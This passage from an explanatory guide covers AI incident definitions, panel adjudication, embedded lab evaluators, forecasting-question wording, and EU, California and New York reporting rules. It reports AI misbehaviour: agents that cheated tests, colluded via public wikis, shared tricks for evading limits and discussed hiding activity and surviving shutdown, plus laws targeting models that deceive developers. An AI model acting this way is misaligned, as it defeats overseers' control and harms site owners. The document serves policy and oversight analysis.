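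A drafter could use this method to test a definition before anyone relies on it, by giving two panels the same 20 files and asking each to predict how the other will vote. If the predictions are poor, either the wording or the files are unclear. Good predictions are weaker evidence that both are clear, because two panels with the same prejudice will also predict each other well. Karger and colleagues treat such scores as imperfect proxies for accuracy, and they design the rules to discourage collusion and lazy guessing.

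### What clinical trials show

Medical researchers have used panels for decades to decide whether an event happened. In a large drug trial, a doctor at one of the hospitals may report that a patient had a heart attack. A central committee of specialists then checks the patient's records against a written definition, usually without knowing whether the patient received the drug or a placebo.

The case for blinding assessors in this way is strong. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson et al., 2012) examined 21 trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same kind of outcome. The unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's benefit, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% on average. Most of the outcomes were subjective, so the result is more relevant to distress or "ordinary friction" than to deaths.

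The case for the committee itself is weaker. A Cochrane review, *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment on treatment effect estimates* (Ndounga Diakou et al., 2016), compared central committees with doctors at the trial sites. It pooled 47 trials with about 275,000 patients and divided the odds ratio from one kind of assessor by the odds ratio from the other, so a result of 1 means no difference. The result was 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.97 to 1.04.

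These findings fit together reasonably well. In many of the trials the site doctors did not know the treatment either, so the committee had little bias to remove. The Cochrane reviewers suggest that committees may matter most when site doctors know the treatment and misclassification is likely. An AI company assessing its own product is in roughly that position, only worse, since it also has money at stake. The evidence therefore supports an outside panel for AI cases, but the benefit comes from who is kept ignorant or disinterested and not from the committee's prestige. (It is also indirect evidence, because an average treatment effect can be correct even when assessors misclassify many individual patients.)

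### Rules for a panel on AI incidents

Blinding is partly feasible. A clerk can replace names, so that the panel reads about "Company A's chatbot", and can leave out how much money depends on the decision. This works for an obscure refund dispute, but when 700 agents attack a well-known platform, every competent panel member will recognise the case, and the only protection is to choose members with no stake in it. The clerk can still hide the outcome from anyone judging foreseeability. For the Hugging Face attack, the clerk would give them a file that ends on 10 July, the day before the attack began.

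Somebody also has to choose which cases the panel sees. A clinical trial committee can reject a false alarm, but it can't find a heart attack that no site doctor sent in. Similarly, if a company forwards only the complaints it considers serious, even a panel that judges every case correctly will miss any incidents among the rest. One remedy is to have the panel review a random sample of the complaints the company dismissed.

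Written reasons let other people catch mistakes, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal's ruling contains two. It lists the tickets at C$794.98 and C$845.38, which add up to C$1,640.36, but gives the total as C$1,630.36. It also gives the outbound bereavement fare as C$474.23, when the parts add up to C$464.23. Each error reduced Moffatt's damages by C$10, so they should have been C$670.88. Readers could not have found either error if Rivers had published only the award.

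Reasons can also reveal a problem with how panels vote. Suppose an event counts as an incident only if there was serious harm and the AI system caused it.

| | Serious harm? | AI caused it? | Incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of a panel can accept each of the two conditions for an incident while a majority also rejects the conclusion that an incident occurred. Counting votes on each condition and counting votes on the conclusion are both defensible, but the definition must specify which to use before the first case arrives. Voting on each condition is usually better for a standing panel, because its published reasons then support its verdict and later panels can follow them.

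A panel with an odd number of judges can still tie. One of five may have to step aside because she once worked for the company, or the votes may split two for "yes", two for "no" and one for "unassessable". The simplest rule is that a "yes" needs a majority of the judges who sit, and anything less is a "no". This puts the burden of proof on whoever says an incident occurred, as the tribunal put it on Moffatt. An archive might prefer the opposite default and record a tied case with a note that the panel was divided.

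Appeals correct some errors but delay the answer, and a rich loser can keep appealing until it gets a friendlier panel. A reasonable compromise is to allow one appeal, within 30 days and to different people, on the ground that the panel misapplied a rule, made an arithmetic error or overlooked evidence that existed on the closing date. After that, the answer should stand even if it is wrong. To save the panel's time, one reviewer can decide the clear cases and send only the doubtful ones to the panel. If five judges each spend two hours per case on 100 cases a year, they use 1,000 hours, about half of a full-time job.

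### Outside evaluators inside the labs

Until recently, panels and editors could learn what happened inside an AI company only if the company told them. That began to change in September 2026, when Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Such evaluators could in principle decide whether events that appear only in a company's logs count as incidents, but their contracts would determine whether they could make those decisions public.

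Anthropic's terms for outside evaluators have become looser. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for the evaluator METR under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review, though Anthropic made no redactions. In mid-October, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto that team's reports, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

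METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) shows that an evaluator with inside access can disagree in public. METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of mid-July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI's programme is more restrictive. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and states that the access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working for four months on whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Mowshowitz's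 *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's terms for publication in more detail.

| Agreement | What the developer can hold back | What the evaluator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | Any part of the review, or all of it | State whether Anthropic made redactions |
| METR's November review of Anthropic | Non-public information | Disclose redactions, and whether findings depended significantly on them |
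| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Control the rest of the report, say if restrictions affected the conclusions, and send the full version to a board committee |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Explain how redactions affect the conclusions |

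Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that evaluators need such conversations to find their blind spots, and that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

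A dispute over scope followed within weeks. By 4 December, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too much for Apollo to reach a definite finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Apollo's head of research said that OpenAI now took the assessment to cover "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Whoever is right, an adjudicator is less independent than its editorial rights suggest if its access depends on how the company reads the contract.

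Payment raises a similar doubt, because an evaluator that hopes to be hired again has a reason to soften its criticism even if nobody edits its text. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, although OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but concedes that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

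Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. The same is true of incident definitions. If an adjudicator rules that an event was "not an incident" without giving reasons, the next adjudicator has no reasoning to follow, and outsiders have no way to notice a mistake like the tribunal's.

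A definition that relies on an embedded evaluator should therefore specify how to treat a partly redacted finding. The finding could count if the evaluator publishes a yes or no on each condition and states that the redactions did not change the answer. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication, so the definition should also allow for delay. The lack of a published finding should not count as a "no", because if Transluce found that an internal-only model had caused serious harm, OpenAI's board committee would read about it, but Transluce could not publish the result.

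## Writing a forecasting question about AI incidents

People answer a forecasting question by estimating the probability of an event, and somebody later resolves the question, usually as Yes or No. On the forecasting site Metaculus, people submit probabilities and the site combines them. On Manifold, they trade with play money, and the price serves as the probability. If the wording is vague, forecasters on either site have to predict how the resolver will read it as well as what will happen.

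A complete question states the event, the harm threshold, the causal wording, the exclusions, the resolution source (the publication, dataset or body that settles the answer) and the dates. It also needs rules for late evidence, a source that disappears and a case that stays unclear.

### The event and the threshold

Metaculus asked whether an event "precipitated by AI malfunction" will cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage before 2032. The question's writer had posted an earlier draft for comment in *What could small scale disasters from AI look like?*, and that draft only required the event to be "precipitated by AI". A commenter asked how much AI a system like MCAS, the flight-control software behind two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people, would need for its crashes to count. The writer had found no sign that MCAS used AI but did not feel able to judge. Someone also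 suggested addiction to algorithmic feeds, perhaps measured by screen time. The writer answered that screen time can rise for other reasons and that people disagree about whether more of it is bad.

The word "malfunction" excludes the feeds, since a feed that keeps people scrolling is working as designed. The question still needs a definition of AI to determine whether MCAS counts. Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* has a usable definition for agents: a large language model or similar model that can execute commands or code.

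In late 2025 the Metaculus forecast was 80%, according to the list beside a related question, *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, by the users dschwarz and will_aldred (2023). That is surprisingly high compared with the survey results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The survey used a threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion, and the median AI expert gave such an event a 62% chance by the end of 2050 and at most a 25% chance by 2031.

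The dollar thresholds probably matter more than the differences between the two groups of forecasters. If either deaths or damage can qualify an event, it only has to meet the easier threshold, and $1 billion in damage is fairly easy to reach. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike cost businesses several times that. Manifold traders, whose question had a similar $1 billion threshold, gave a 71% chance that an event would qualify by the end of 2030.

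The drafter must also state which financial losses count. US technology stocks lost about $1 trillion in January 2025 when the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became popular, although it had not malfunctioned. The Manifold question excludes such market swings. It also counts each death as $10 million, so an accident with 60 deaths and $500 million of damage totals $1.1 billion and qualifies. The same accident would fall below both thresholds in Metaculus's wording.

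The threshold can apply to one event or to a running total. The Manifold question covers only single events, but one of its examples is a chatbot that convinces 100 people to kill themselves. Unless they all died together, that looks like 100 events, and the resolver would have to ignore either the rule or the example. Another Manifold market, on 1,000 deaths by the end of 2035, uses a running total. Its creator clarified that deaths from a self-driving fleet add up over the years, even if the cars are safer than human drivers. That market counts diffuse harm, such as worse mental health caused by a recommender system, only if an investigation attributes a countable number of deaths to the system.

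### Cause and exclusions

Metaculus also requires that the AI system behaved unexpectedly, that nobody ordered it to cause the disaster, and that the cause wasn't human negligence, such as failing to monitor the system. The first two conditions exclude terrorist attacks that use AI and strikes in which a weapon hits its intended target. The negligence condition could exclude nearly every disaster, because an inquiry into a large accident usually finds that someone skipped a check. The 80% forecast suggests that forecasters don't expect such a strict reading.

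Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* similarly excludes incidents in which operators knew of the risks and ignored them. *The curve of AI death*, whose author runs markets on AI disasters, discusses a pathogen that an AI helped to develop. If the lab had a poor safety record, the author would be less inclined to attribute the outbreak to the AI. Rules like these are reasonable for measuring how dangerous AI is when people handle it carefully, but they leave out disasters caused by carelessness.

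The security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked how many thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage an AI system will cause within three days. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* reproduces his wording, which requires the AI to be the "primary cause", meaning roughly that it is legally or morally at fault. If an AI system designs a bridge that collapses and no human reviewed the design, the AI is at fault. If an engineer works with an AI known to be fallible, reviews the design and signs off on it, the engineer is at fault. Every current AI system is known to be fallible, so a human who properly reviews and approves its work is always the one at fault. The example does not cover an engineer who signs off without reading the design.

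The table applies four questions to the same three events, assuming that each event meets the harm threshold.

| Question | Staff skip required checks and an AI system causes a disaster | An engineer reviews and approves an AI's faulty bridge design | A person orders an AI to cause a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, AI malfunction | No | Depends on whether the review was negligent | No |
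| Manifold, $1 billion or 100 lives | Yes | Unclear | Yes, if the AI does the planning |
| Carlini | Depends on who is at fault | No | Probably not |
| Manifold, damage to a major company | Yes, if the agent itself took the harmful action | No | No |

The last question originally had no rule about human approval. Its creator added one after a trader asked about a $1 billion bug in code written by an AI agent. Testing a draft question against a few awkward cases before publishing it would catch many such gaps.

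Strict wording can also make a Yes resolution almost impossible. In the Manifold market on 2025 incidents, "serious" meant a death, a serious injury or more than $100,000 of damage, excluding test equipment. For incidents involving misaligned agents, somebody also had to demonstrate unambiguously that the AI had acted "maliciously and intentionally". A commenter objected that evidence is never direct and unambiguous, so the market would never resolve Yes. The commenter suggested asking what the market's creator would believe instead.

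The objection is too strong for car crashes, where an official report can confirm that the car was driving itself, but it is nearly right for misaligned agents. Even in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, where investigators could read the agents' reasoning, a strict resolver could deny that the agents were malicious, because they were trying to cheat on a test rather than do harm. Traders nevertheless gave the two misaligned-agent options 46% and 47% in May 2025. They may have expected a lenient resolver or not read the conditions.

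### The resolution source

A question writer can avoid arguments about criteria by deferring to one person's judgment. At the end of 2024 Rob Toews, a venture capitalist who writes for *Forbes*, predicted that "the first real AI safety incident" would occur in 2025. His examples were an AI system that secretly copied itself to another server or hid its abilities, probably without harming anyone. The creator of the Manifold market *10. The first real AI safety incident will occur* promised to follow Toews's own verdict, even if others disagreed. The market's probability was 40% in October 2025.

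Toews (2025) marked himself wrong in *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions*, which counts as No under the market's rule. He considered Chinese state-sponsored hackers' use of Anthropic's Claude to break into organisations, but excluded it because humans had set the goals. A looser question could have included it. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) required only that an attack use language models "in some important way", though it closed before 2025 and resolved No.

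Traders knew that Toews would decide the outcome, but they still had to guess his decision. One wrote that they would gladly bet the price down to 20% if the criteria were stricter and Toews were not judging himself. That trader then created the market on 2025 incidents.

A question can also resolve based on what people believe. The infrastructure question by dschwarz and will_aldred required a disaster to be "widely attributed" to an AI cyberattack before 2025, and it resolved No. Anyone can check press coverage for an attribution, but such a question would resolve Yes on a false rumour that everyone repeated, and No if nobody noticed that an attack used AI.

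Many drafters would rather base the question on an incident database. Entries are public and dated, and they can appear quickly. One OECD monitor entry on the Hugging Face attack is dated 21 July 2026, the same day OpenAI disclosed its models' role. If a question had asked only whether the monitor would list such an attack as an incident in July, anyone could have resolved it that day.

But a forecast of a database's count is also a forecast of how its editors or software will record incidents. The OECD monitor has three entries for this one breach, so a count of entries would include it three times. Or suppose a database normally adds 20 records a month, and in December its editors also clear a backlog of 60. The year's total rises from 240 to 300 even though incidents have not become more frequent. If the editors then merge 30 duplicates, the total falls to 270.

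Rule changes, such as the AI Incident Database's new guide in October 2026, are harder to predict. The OECD is developing an open submission process and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor. Either change could increase the number of entries even if incidents don't increase. The OECD warns that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views, so a question should name the monitor, not the OECD, as its source.

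Resolving a question by a database's count makes sense when the count itself is of interest, for instance to someone planning how many editors to hire. The question should then count records by the date of the event, set a date for downloading the data, and state how to treat duplicates. If the question is about harm in the world, a database is better used to find candidate events than to decide which ones qualify. The resolver can read the sources behind an entry and apply the question's own criteria.

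### Dates, late evidence and unclear cases

A question needs one deadline for the event and a later one for the evidence. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* uses 31 December 2026 for both. A trader was told that any incident in 2026 counts, even one from before the market opened, but the criteria still require public documentation by the end of the year. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed an intrusion from January, a delay of about eight months. With the same delay, an incident in May or later would be disclosed too late to count.

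Allowing six extra months for evidence would catch many of these cases, though traders would have to wait longer for their winnings. After those six months, the answer should stand even if new evidence contradicts it. Web pages can also change or disappear, so the question should name a backup source and allow archived copies.

Two sources can also disagree. According to *When prediction markets fail*, a newsletter from the investment firm a16z crypto, people traded more than $6 million on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, but the opposition and international observers alleged fraud, so "official information" and "a consensus of credible reporting" pointed to different winners. An AI company and a regulator could disagree about an incident in the same way, so the question should rank its sources.

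If the case stays unclear, the resolver can choose No, cancel the question (usually written N/A) or resolve to a percentage. The creator of the $1 billion Manifold question planned to use N/A for any year with only borderline events. A trader preferred a percentage, objecting that N/A takes back profits already made. The creator was willing to consider 50% but thought more precise percentages would be too subjective.

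The choice affects the forecast from the start. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a clear Yes, a 20% chance of an unclear case and a 60% chance of a clear No.

| Rule for unclear cases | Fair price |
|---|---|
| Resolve No | 20% |
| Cancel | 20 / (20 + 60) = 25% |
| Resolve to 50% | 20 + 10 = 30% |

Cancelling raises the price above 20% because traders get their money back in unclear cases and so can ignore them.

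Disputes also arise when a question rests on a false premise. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* included an option on whether GPT-4o would remain free in ChatGPT. The creator resolved the option No after discovering that he had been looking at a paid account. A trader argued that it should resolve N/A, which cancels the bets, since a model that was not free at the start of the year could not "remain" free at the end. The creator replied that GPT-4o had been free until August 2025, so the premise was valid. The trader was right about the wording, because the question covered 2026. But cancelling would have taken the profit from people who had checked the facts and bet No. Before anyone bets, the rules should state how a question resolves if its premise is false.

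Sometimes the resolver makes a mistake. Manifold's question *If AGI turns out to be a disaster* was about the main cause of a disaster from artificial general intelligence, and someone resolved it although no such disaster had happened. Traders protested, and the decision was reversed for lack of a "consensus of authoritative sources".

Even an exact criterion can disappoint people who have read only the title. In Manifold's *Will there be an AI culture war in 2025?* (2025), a Yes required a congressional hearing devoted primarily to chatbots' political bias or to particular chatbot answers. The question resolved No. One trader cited a podcast that had revisited the original prediction and thought the answer should be Yes, which was a reasonable reading of the title but did not meet the criterion.

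A similar gap appeared in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey question about when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count because both models had already been released.

For some questions, no wording works well enough. *AI safety forecasting questions* marks those that may be unresolvable and suggests commissioning a group of forecasters to estimate the answers.

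### How vagueness enters a price

Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, but the question describes it so vaguely that the resolver would count it only half the time. The fair price is 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%. Someone who sees that price may conclude that traders think the event has a 15% chance, when they think it has a 30% chance and the vague wording accounts for the difference. If the creator then clarifies that the event would count, the price doubles to 30% without any news about AI.

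Vagueness can also push a price up, because the resolver may accept something less than the intended event:

P(Yes) = P(event) × P(accepted if it happens) + P(no event) × P(something else accepted)

If the resolver would accept a lesser event in 20% of the cases where the real one doesn't happen, the price becomes 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 29%. This is close to the true 30% only because the lesser events wrongly counted (14%) nearly offset the real events that go uncounted (15%).

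In one market from early 2026, most of the uncertainty seems to have been about how the resolver would judge the question. Manifold's *Will a clawdbot have been proven to have exfiltrated* (2026) concerned an AI assistant, later renamed OpenClaw, that people run on their own computers. The criteria required proof that the assistant had sent data to another computer without human instruction, and demonstrations by security researchers counted. Traders pointed to several published demonstrations, but the prices in their comments stayed near 50%, and the price was 67% in early February or later. An automated trader commented that the main risk was how the creator would interpret the criteria, and another asked who would define proof.

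Manifold's question *By March, will >10 agent on moltbook be jailbroken* had no criteria. Traders had to predict whether more than ten agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, would be jailbroken and share sensitive information. One team of traders reported that agents were already posting passwords and access keys in public. The team thought ten would be trivially easy to reach if "jailbroken" included badly instructed agents, but much harder if it covered only deliberate attacks. The price of 65% is therefore weak evidence of how secure the agents were.

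Forecasters can make such prices more informative by publishing both the chance that the event happens and the chance that it counts if it does.

### Rewriting a weak question

The Manifold market on loss of control, which was at 25%, has a threshold, a deadline and a list of sources, but most of its clauses are open to dispute. Here is a version for 2027, titled "Will an AI agent exceed its instructions and cause at least $100 million in direct losses in 2027?"

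| Part | Original | Problem | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | The AI operates in ways its developers did not intend, evades oversight or "behaves autonomously in harmful ways" | Any wrong answer is unintended | An AI agent that can run commands or use tools takes an action that its operator and user have not authorised |
| Threshold | Over $100 million, including harm from market disruptions | A fall in a share price could count | At least $100 million in repair costs, lost assets and lost revenue within 90 days, before refunds and insurance; share prices do not count |
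| Cause | The AI "directly causes" the damage | "Directly" has no definition | The losses would probably not have happened if the agent had stayed within its instructions |
| Exclusions | Human misuse, or a system operating as designed | Unclear when staff are careless | Exclude losses that a person intended; include cases in which supervisors were careless |
| Source | Databases, filings, court papers and major news outlets | No order of priority | Use a court's or regulator's finding first, then the affected organisation's accounts, then two independent news reports |
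| Dates | Incident and documentation both by 31 December | Misses late discoveries | The action happens in 2027 (UTC); evidence counts until 30 June 2028 |
| Late evidence | No rule | Somebody may try to reopen the answer | Ignore anything published after 30 June 2028 |
| Missing source or unclear case | No rule | The creator has to improvise | Use archived copies; if the case is still unclear, a named panel votes, and without a majority for Yes the answer is No |

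The original market's background mentions a chatbot's mistake that cut a company's value by $100 billion within hours. A literal reader could count a similar mistake as loss of control, although the creator probably didn't want that. The rewritten question excludes it because the chatbot took no unauthorised action and falls in share price don't count.

An attack like the one on Hugging Face would meet the event clause, because the agents' instructions allowed them to exploit only one weakness, so the answer would depend on the losses, which an accountant can estimate. If a fraudster tricked an agent into sending him $100 million, the answer would be No, because a person intended the loss. If an agent deleted a company's main database after staff ignored two warnings, the answer would be Yes, provided the losses were large enough.

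The rewrite leaves out deaths and injuries, as the original largely did. To include them, the drafter could write a second question or add a fixed value for each death, such as the $10 million used in the earlier market.

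## Writing a reporting threshold into law or company policy

A badly worded reporting threshold can let a company stay silent about something dangerous or flood a regulator with trivial reports, whereas a badly worded forecasting question only costs traders some play money. The threshold also has to work for companies that would usually rather not report, and for events its drafters never imagined. One such event happened in the summer of 2026, when AI agents built by OpenAI filled a small German wiki with thousands of messages to one another.

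### The takeover of DseWiki

DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, was dormant before the agents arrived. According to Business Today (2026), its moderator first noticed spam on 2 June and faced thousands of edits a week by 16 June. For six weeks the moderator spent part of every evening deleting pages one at a time.

In late August, researchers including Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale found the pages while searching the internet for unauthorised behaviour by AI agents. They shared their findings with Reuters, which reported more than 15,000 edits. *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026), an AFP story in Deccan Chronicle, reports about 18,000 messages.

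Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the agents were apparently taking a test of web research, for which they had access to the web. They worked out that they could write to public wikis, and used DseWiki to swap answers and share tricks for getting around the limits on them. Some discussed hiding their behaviour, using the anonymity software Tor, and preserving their messages after a shutdown.

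OpenAI confirmed its role within about a day of the story, although its leadership had reportedly known for weeks. Reuters later found that agents had used at least ten more sites. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, said OpenAI had not contacted him.

On 7 September a European Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that the Commission had "received an incident report". *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) notes that the Commission did not give the report's date or the legal provision behind it. OpenAI's filing therefore doesn't show that the law required a report.

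The known harm is small, though its exact size is uncertain. Reuters reported that the site's operator spent "hours" cleaning up, while Business Today put the moderator's work at tens of hours. Twenty hours over 42 evenings would be about half an hour a night. Nobody was hurt, and the public accounts mention no stolen data. Still, many people would want a regulator to know that thousands of agents had evaded their developer's limits and used a stranger's website to do it.

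### The EU's "serious incident"

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

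Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report such incidents to national authorities. High-risk systems include those used for hiring and credit scoring and many built into medical devices, but usually not ordinary chatbots.

The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025 and does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026. The draft's explanation of how severe each harm must be is less successful than its but-for test of causation.

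For health, the draft includes psychological illness that impairs a person's daily life. This threshold is sensible because it excludes a bad evening but includes a depression that keeps somebody off work, even without a hospital stay. Somebody still has to judge when daily life is impaired. A student who stops attending lectures for two months would clearly qualify, but one who attends and can't concentrate might not.

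The draft treats property damage as serious if it exceeds 5% of the purchase price. Used alone, this test would count €3 of damage by a faulty warehouse robot to a €50 toaster (6%) but exclude €900,000 of damage to a building that cost €20 million (4.5%). Adding absolute limits would fix both cases, for example by counting any damage above €100,000 and ignoring any below €500.

Under the draft guidance, an infringement of fundamental rights counts only if it interferes with rights significantly and "on a large scale". The Act has no such condition, and it uses the word "serious" for the other three harms but not for this one. The added threshold is understandable, because without it every unlawful decision by a hiring system might need its own report. But guidance does not bind the courts, so a company that relied on it could still have broken the law.

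The scale condition also conflicts with an example the draft uses to explain indirect harm, in which an AI system wrongly assesses a person's creditworthiness and the bank then refuses a loan. Refusing one loan causes no death, disruption to infrastructure or property damage, so it could only be a serious incident as an infringement of rights, and one refusal is hardly "large scale".

The example could be meant to illustrate only the word "indirectly", or the refused applicant could be the first known case of a fault that affects many others. If the model wrongly refuses 2% of 50,000 applicants, it harms 1,000 people, and the provider may know about only one of them. The guidance would be clearer if it required the provider to check similar decisions after one confirmed error, and to report if the check finds, say, 100 more.

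### When Article 73 applies

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for one of these rules, the rights assessment that Article 27 requires from some organisations that use such systems.

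Article 73 is in a different chapter from Article 27, and the postponement does not cover that chapter directly, but it still delays the duty to report in practice. Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. The duty should therefore take practical effect in December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only infringements of rights, because EU device law already requires manufacturers to report deaths and injuries.

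### The Code of Practice and near misses

OpenAI's agents fall under a different part of the Act, Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

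The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. These deadlines apply to a first report, which can be incomplete.

Hennis notes that the Code also mentions near misses, which appear nowhere in the Act. Signatories must reassess their whole safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. These events are also grounds for updating a model's safety report, and signatories draw on them when looking for new risks. However, signatories don't have to report individual near misses to the AI Office.

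Including near misses in the Code makes sense because the disasters it is meant to prevent are rare. Suppose a developer believes its safeguards will fail seriously once in 50 years. Ten years without a serious failure would be weak evidence for this, because there would be a fair chance of the same result if the real rate were once in 15 years. But if near misses rise from two a year to twelve, the developer learns within a year that something has changed.

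An event is a near miss only if it nearly caused a particular harm. The agents on DseWiki were not obviously close to causing a death or a power cut, so a company could argue that the episode was not a near miss. It was a warning sign, which is a wider category, and neither the Act nor the Code clearly requires anyone to report warning signs.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of frontier models, which it defines by the very large amount of computing used to train them. Such a developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

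1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

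A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law counts only harm caused in certain ways, such as by a model helping somebody build a biological weapon.

The first three triggers require serious harm that has already happened. If a model escaped its developer's control and stole $500 million without injuring anyone, none of the three would apply. The fourth requires no harm, so it is the only trigger that can give early warning. It is also the hardest to apply, because someone has to judge the risk of a catastrophe from an act of deception.

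The exception for evaluations is well drafted. Testers often try to provoke deception, and without the exception a thorough developer would have to report its successful tests. The exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit" the behaviour, so a model that deceives its developer during an unrelated test can still trigger a report.

New York's RAISE Act began with a broader definition. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model acting without a user's request and the failure of technical controls, if either event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments brought the act close to SB 53, including in what counts as a critical safety incident, but kept a much shorter reporting deadline.

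| Rule | Deadline for a first report | Who receives it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authorities | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | Without undue delay; the Code allows 2 to 15 days | The AI Office | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
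| SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; any suitable authority for an imminent risk | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as amended | 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |

A reporting deadline needs a defined starting point. Suppose engineers notice odd messages on day 1, suspect their own agents on day 5 and confirm the suspicion on day 30. A 15-day deadline would expire on day 16, 20 or 45, depending on whether it runs from the first observation, the suspicion or the confirmation. If it runs only from confirmation, a company has a reason to investigate slowly. Reasonable suspicion is the better starting point, as long as the company can correct its first report later.

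### Applying the definitions to the wiki

The wiki incident does not fit the EU's definition well. Nobody died or fell ill, and no critical infrastructure stopped working. Hennis also finds no published account of a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, and doubts that filling a dormant wiki with chatter counts as serious harm to property. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, notes that the incident fits neither of the Code's main categories, security breaches and serious harm.

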